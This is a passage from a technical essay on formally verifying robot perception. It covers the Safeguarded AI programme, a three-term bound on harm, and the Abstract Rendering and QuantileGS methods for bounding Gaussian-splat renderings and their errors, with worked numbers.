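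Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. This answer works well for a lock or a computer chip but less well for perception, since nobody designs the street that a car drives down, though a factory could restrict its workcells to objects in the robot's library. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but considers it no substitute for work on AI safety and doubts that it could compete with generally capable AI.

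Dalrymple's own programme, Safeguarded AI, funded by Britain's public Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has since changed course. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving so fast that training specialised ones was no longer worth the money. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that by May 2026 the programme had moved £18 million from that work to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also considers it less likely that countries will agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers. The programme's first area of application is cybersecurity, where Dalrymple's leading idea was a verified firewall. A firewall can read every bit of its input exactly, so the problem of perception hardly arises.

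### Adding up the risk

We can put Dickson's objection into numbers. Suppose a robot acts only if its calculated posterior risk is below some limit. Harm can still happen in three ways: the scene lies outside the model, the scene lies inside it but the inference failed, or both were fine and the state was unsafe anyway. Let M be the event that the scene is outside the model, and F the event that inference failed, so that the true posterior risk was above the limit. Then

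P(harm) ≤ P(M) + P(F and not M) + P(harm, not M and not F)

The inequality holds without any assumption that the events are independent, because every case of harm falls under one of the three terms.

Let the limit on posterior risk be one in a million. Suppose that one scene in a thousand is outside the model, and that inference fails in one scene in ten thousand. The sum is

0.001 + 0.0001 + 0.000001 = 0.001101

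or about one in 900. A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day could cause up to 11 accidents a day. Ten of these would come from scenes outside the model and one from failed inference. The risk that the robot actually calculated would add only one accident every hundred days. Making the posterior risk a thousand times smaller would change the total by less than 0.1%.

The true figure could be much lower, since not every unmodelled scene leads to harm. If only one in a hundred does, the first term contributes one in 100,000, still ten times the posterior risk. But the model can't be used to estimate that fraction, because it leaves those scenes out. Showing by testing that fewer than one scene in a million lies outside the model would require about three million representative scenes with no exceptions, and a way to recognise exceptions.

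Residuals can be used for the run-time monitoring in Ammann's plans, which checks whether incoming observations are consistent with the model. If a monitor catches 99% of the scenes outside the model and the robot can then stop safely, the first term falls from one in a thousand to one in 100,000. Failed inference is then the largest term, and the total is about one in 9,000. The monitor would still miss the child's cup with its second handle hidden, because the ordinary mug fits every observed point.

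The second term is easier to test because simulated scenes always fall within the model. About 30,000 simulated scenes without a failure would support a failure rate of at most one in ten thousand with 95% confidence, if the simulated scenes are as hard to interpret as real ones.

The third term depends on the prior. If some scenes occur up to k times as often as the prior assumes, the third term can be up to k times the calculated risk. If k is 50, a calculated risk of one in a million could be as high as one in 20,000.

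Errors also accumulate over time. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe within the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and a thousand steps, this lower bound is only about 37%.

### Bounding every image from a range of cameras

A verifier could avoid relying on a prior, and much of the difficulty of inference, by proving that an action is safe in every scene that fits the data. It would have to rule out the infinitely many scenes that don't fit. A method published in 2025 might help, although it was designed for a different purpose.

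Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Rendering*, calculate limits on every pixel for a whole range of camera positions at once. Their scenes consist of Gaussian splats, which are soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs. Software can learn them from photographs, and a detailed scene may contain hundreds of thousands. Here is how the calculation works for one blob and one pixel, if the camera can be anywhere along a 10 cm track:

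1. Convert the blob's position to the camera's coordinates. Its sideways position now covers a range of 10 cm.
2. Project it onto the image. At a distance of 2 metres and a focal length of 100 pixels, the blob's centre can be anywhere along 5 pixels.
3. Calculate how opaque the blob is at our pixel, which lies at one end of those 5 pixels. If the blob has a peak opacity of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 3 pixels, its opacity a at our pixel is between 0.22 and 0.9.
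4. Blend it with whatever is behind it. If the blob has a brightness of 1 and the wall behind it 0.2, the pixel's brightness is a + (1 − a) × 0.2, which is between 0.38 and 0.92.

Simple interval arithmetic gives a worse answer at the last step because it treats the two appearances of a as unrelated and adds their extremes. The resulting range is 0.24 to 1.06, and its upper end is brighter than white. Li and colleagues reduce this problem by bounding each quantity with linear functions of the camera's position instead of fixed numbers, which preserves part of the relationship between the two appearances.

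Two operations needed special treatment. Step 3 uses the inverse of the matrix that describes the blob's shape in the image, and inverting a range of matrices can produce enormous ranges, much like dividing by a number that might be close to zero. Li and colleagues instead use a series around a reference matrix X₀. If Δ = (X₀ − X)X₀⁻¹ has a size below one, the error after k terms beyond the first is at most

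‖X₀⁻¹‖ × ‖Δ‖ᵏ⁺¹ / (1 − ‖Δ‖)

For ‖Δ‖ = 0.5 and k = 8, that is about 0.4% of ‖X₀⁻¹‖. In a small example, the range for the inverse had a width of 1.22 with the usual method, 0.70 with the series, and 0.66 with random sampling. The range can still be wide for long, thin blobs. For one of them, varying a matrix entry by about 1% gave a range from 38 to 52 in the inverse.

The other difficulty is that a renderer sorts blobs and blends them from front to back, but their order may change if the camera moves. Allowing every blob to take every possible place in the order can count the same blob several times and turn the upper limit white. Li and colleagues therefore compare the blobs in pairs and calculate how much each would hide the other. For a fixed camera, this gives the same picture as sorting.

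The researchers proved that the true rendering always lies within the computed limits, but those limits can be wide. They measured the average distance between the upper and lower colours, on a scale where black and white are 1.73 apart. When a camera facing a Lego bulldozer turned on the spot through 0.1 radians (about six degrees), the average distance was 0.51, compared with 0.22 in random samples. In a real garden, a shift of only 5 cm gave 1.10, compared with 0.08 in the samples, so the limits excluded very little. Splitting the range into smaller pieces tightens the limits but takes longer. Running times ranged from 143 seconds for a 48 by 48 image to 138 minutes for an 80 by 80 image with 60 pieces.

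*Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same main title, extended the method to neural radiance fields (NeRFs), which store a scene in a neural network. It also fed the limits into other networks to prove that a classifier, pose estimator or detector works over a range of camera positions. The table compares the share of small camera ranges where every random sample was correct with the share where the method proved correctness.

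| Network | Object and scene type | Correct in samples | Proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Aeroplane, splats | 96.0% | 74.5% | 19 hours |
| Classifier | Truck, splats | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16 hours |
| Classifier | Car, NeRF | 75.9% | 42.1% | 2 hours |
| Pose estimator | Aeroplane, splats | 52.4% | 23.3% | 6 hours |
| Pose estimator | Truck, NeRF | 75.1% | 70.0% | 53 minutes |
| Detector | Aeroplane, splats | 81.5% | 51.4% | 7 hours |

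For the aeroplane, Ji and colleagues tested the classifier over a full circle around the object, which they divided into 62,832 parts. With the camera 40 metres away, each part is only 4 mm long, but together they cover a much larger change of viewpoint than the hundredth of a millimetre in the verification competition's benchmark.

### Could such limits rule out scenes?

Both papers start from a known scene and ask what a camera could see. Perception needs the reverse. The same limits could serve there too, because Li and colleagues also tested ranges of scenes, such as trees that could stand anywhere along a metre. Let B be a range of scene hypotheses, and suppose that the method limits the brightness of pixel i to between lᵢ and uᵢ for every scene in B. If the photograph has brightness Iᵢ there, every scene in B misses it by at least

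gᵢ = max(0, lᵢ − Iᵢ, Iᵢ − uᵢ)

so the standardised squared residuals of every scene in B add up to at least Σᵢ (gᵢ / σ)². If this exceeds the cutoff for an acceptable fit, we can discard all of B without examining any single scene in it. If it doesn't, we split B and try again.

Suppose that every scene in B gives ten particular pixels a brightness between 0.6 and 0.8, that those pixels have a brightness of 0.3 in the photograph, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02. Each pixel is then off by at least 15 standard deviations. Squared and added, these ten errors come to at least 2,250, while the total for a correct scene should be around 100 in a 100-pixel image, so all of B is ruled out. If the limits were 0.2 and 0.9 instead, these pixels would rule out nothing, because 0.3 lies between them.

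Whatever survives contains every scene in the original range that fits, which is exactly the kind of larger set that Talak and colleagues' proof allows. A verifier could then check that an action is safe throughout that set. The limits would also provide a guaranteed ceiling on posterior probability. If B* is a small range around the best scene found,

P(B | I) ≤ [P(B) × highest likelihood in B] / [P(B*) × lowest likelihood in B*]

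A system that used this upper bound to limit the risk would no longer need to rely on its search, so the second of the three risk terms would disappear except for software errors.

Neither paper tries to rule out continuous ranges of scenes by rendering them. They discuss only one earlier method for such images, which handles scenes made of triangles, and it was also designed to verify camera-based systems. Among the searches described earlier, PERCH comes closest, since it discards groups of scenes using a lower bound on their error, but it works on a grid and so doesn't cover the poses in between. Ruling out continuous ranges this way seems to be an open opportunity, at least with splats.

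It would take a lot of computing time. In the aeroplane test, each part took about a second, including the proof about the classifier. At that speed, going once through the 576 million cells of the earlier pose grid would take about 20 years on one machine. Discarding large ranges early would avoid most of that, but the limits are loosest for large ranges. The method also bounds each pixel separately, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge. There may be no single scene that reaches the most favourable value at every pixel, so the calculated minimum error will often be lower than the true one. Underestimating the error is safe, but it means more splitting.

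### Bounding the error of the renderer

All of this assumes that the splats match the real scene, which Ji and colleagues list as a limitation. *QuantileGS* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) addresses that assumption with statistics. The system predicts, for each pixel of a new view, an upper limit on the difference between the rendered colour and the colour a real camera would record.

They leave the splats unchanged and give each one two extra numbers, one for its typical error and one for its 90th-percentile error. The renderer blends these numbers as it blends colours, giving two predicted errors for each pixel. Conformal prediction then corrects the 90th-percentile prediction using photographs not used in the fitting. If a pixel's predictions are 0.02 and 0.06, and the correction adds half the gap between them, the final limit is 0.08.

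The target was for the limits to cover 90% of the pixels in the test photographs. Before the correction, they covered 69.6% in one dataset and 80.1% in another. Afterwards, they covered 89.6% and 92.1%. In the second dataset, the average limit was about 0.09 on a scale from zero to one.

Abstract Rendering covers every pixel and every camera position in a range, but it only compares renderings with one another. QuantileGS compares renderings with real photographs, but its 90% guarantee is an average over pixels and calibration sets. In an 80 by 80 image, about 640 of the 6,400 pixels would exceed their limits on average, and they could all be in one corner. The 90% guarantee also assumes that calibration pixels and new pixels are exchangeable. Xu and colleagues note that keeping the calibration views separate from the test views isn't enough to ensure this.

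In principle, one could combine the two methods by widening each pixel's computed range by its predicted error. Because the error numbers blend like colours, the techniques for bounding colours over a range of cameras might work for them too. But a verifier couldn't discard a range of scenes just because some pixels fall outside the widened limits, since a tenth of them are expected to. Average coverage over all the views also wouldn't reveal a change in the scene. If someone put a mug on the table after the software had learned the splats, every pixel of the mug could exceed its limit and the average would barely change.
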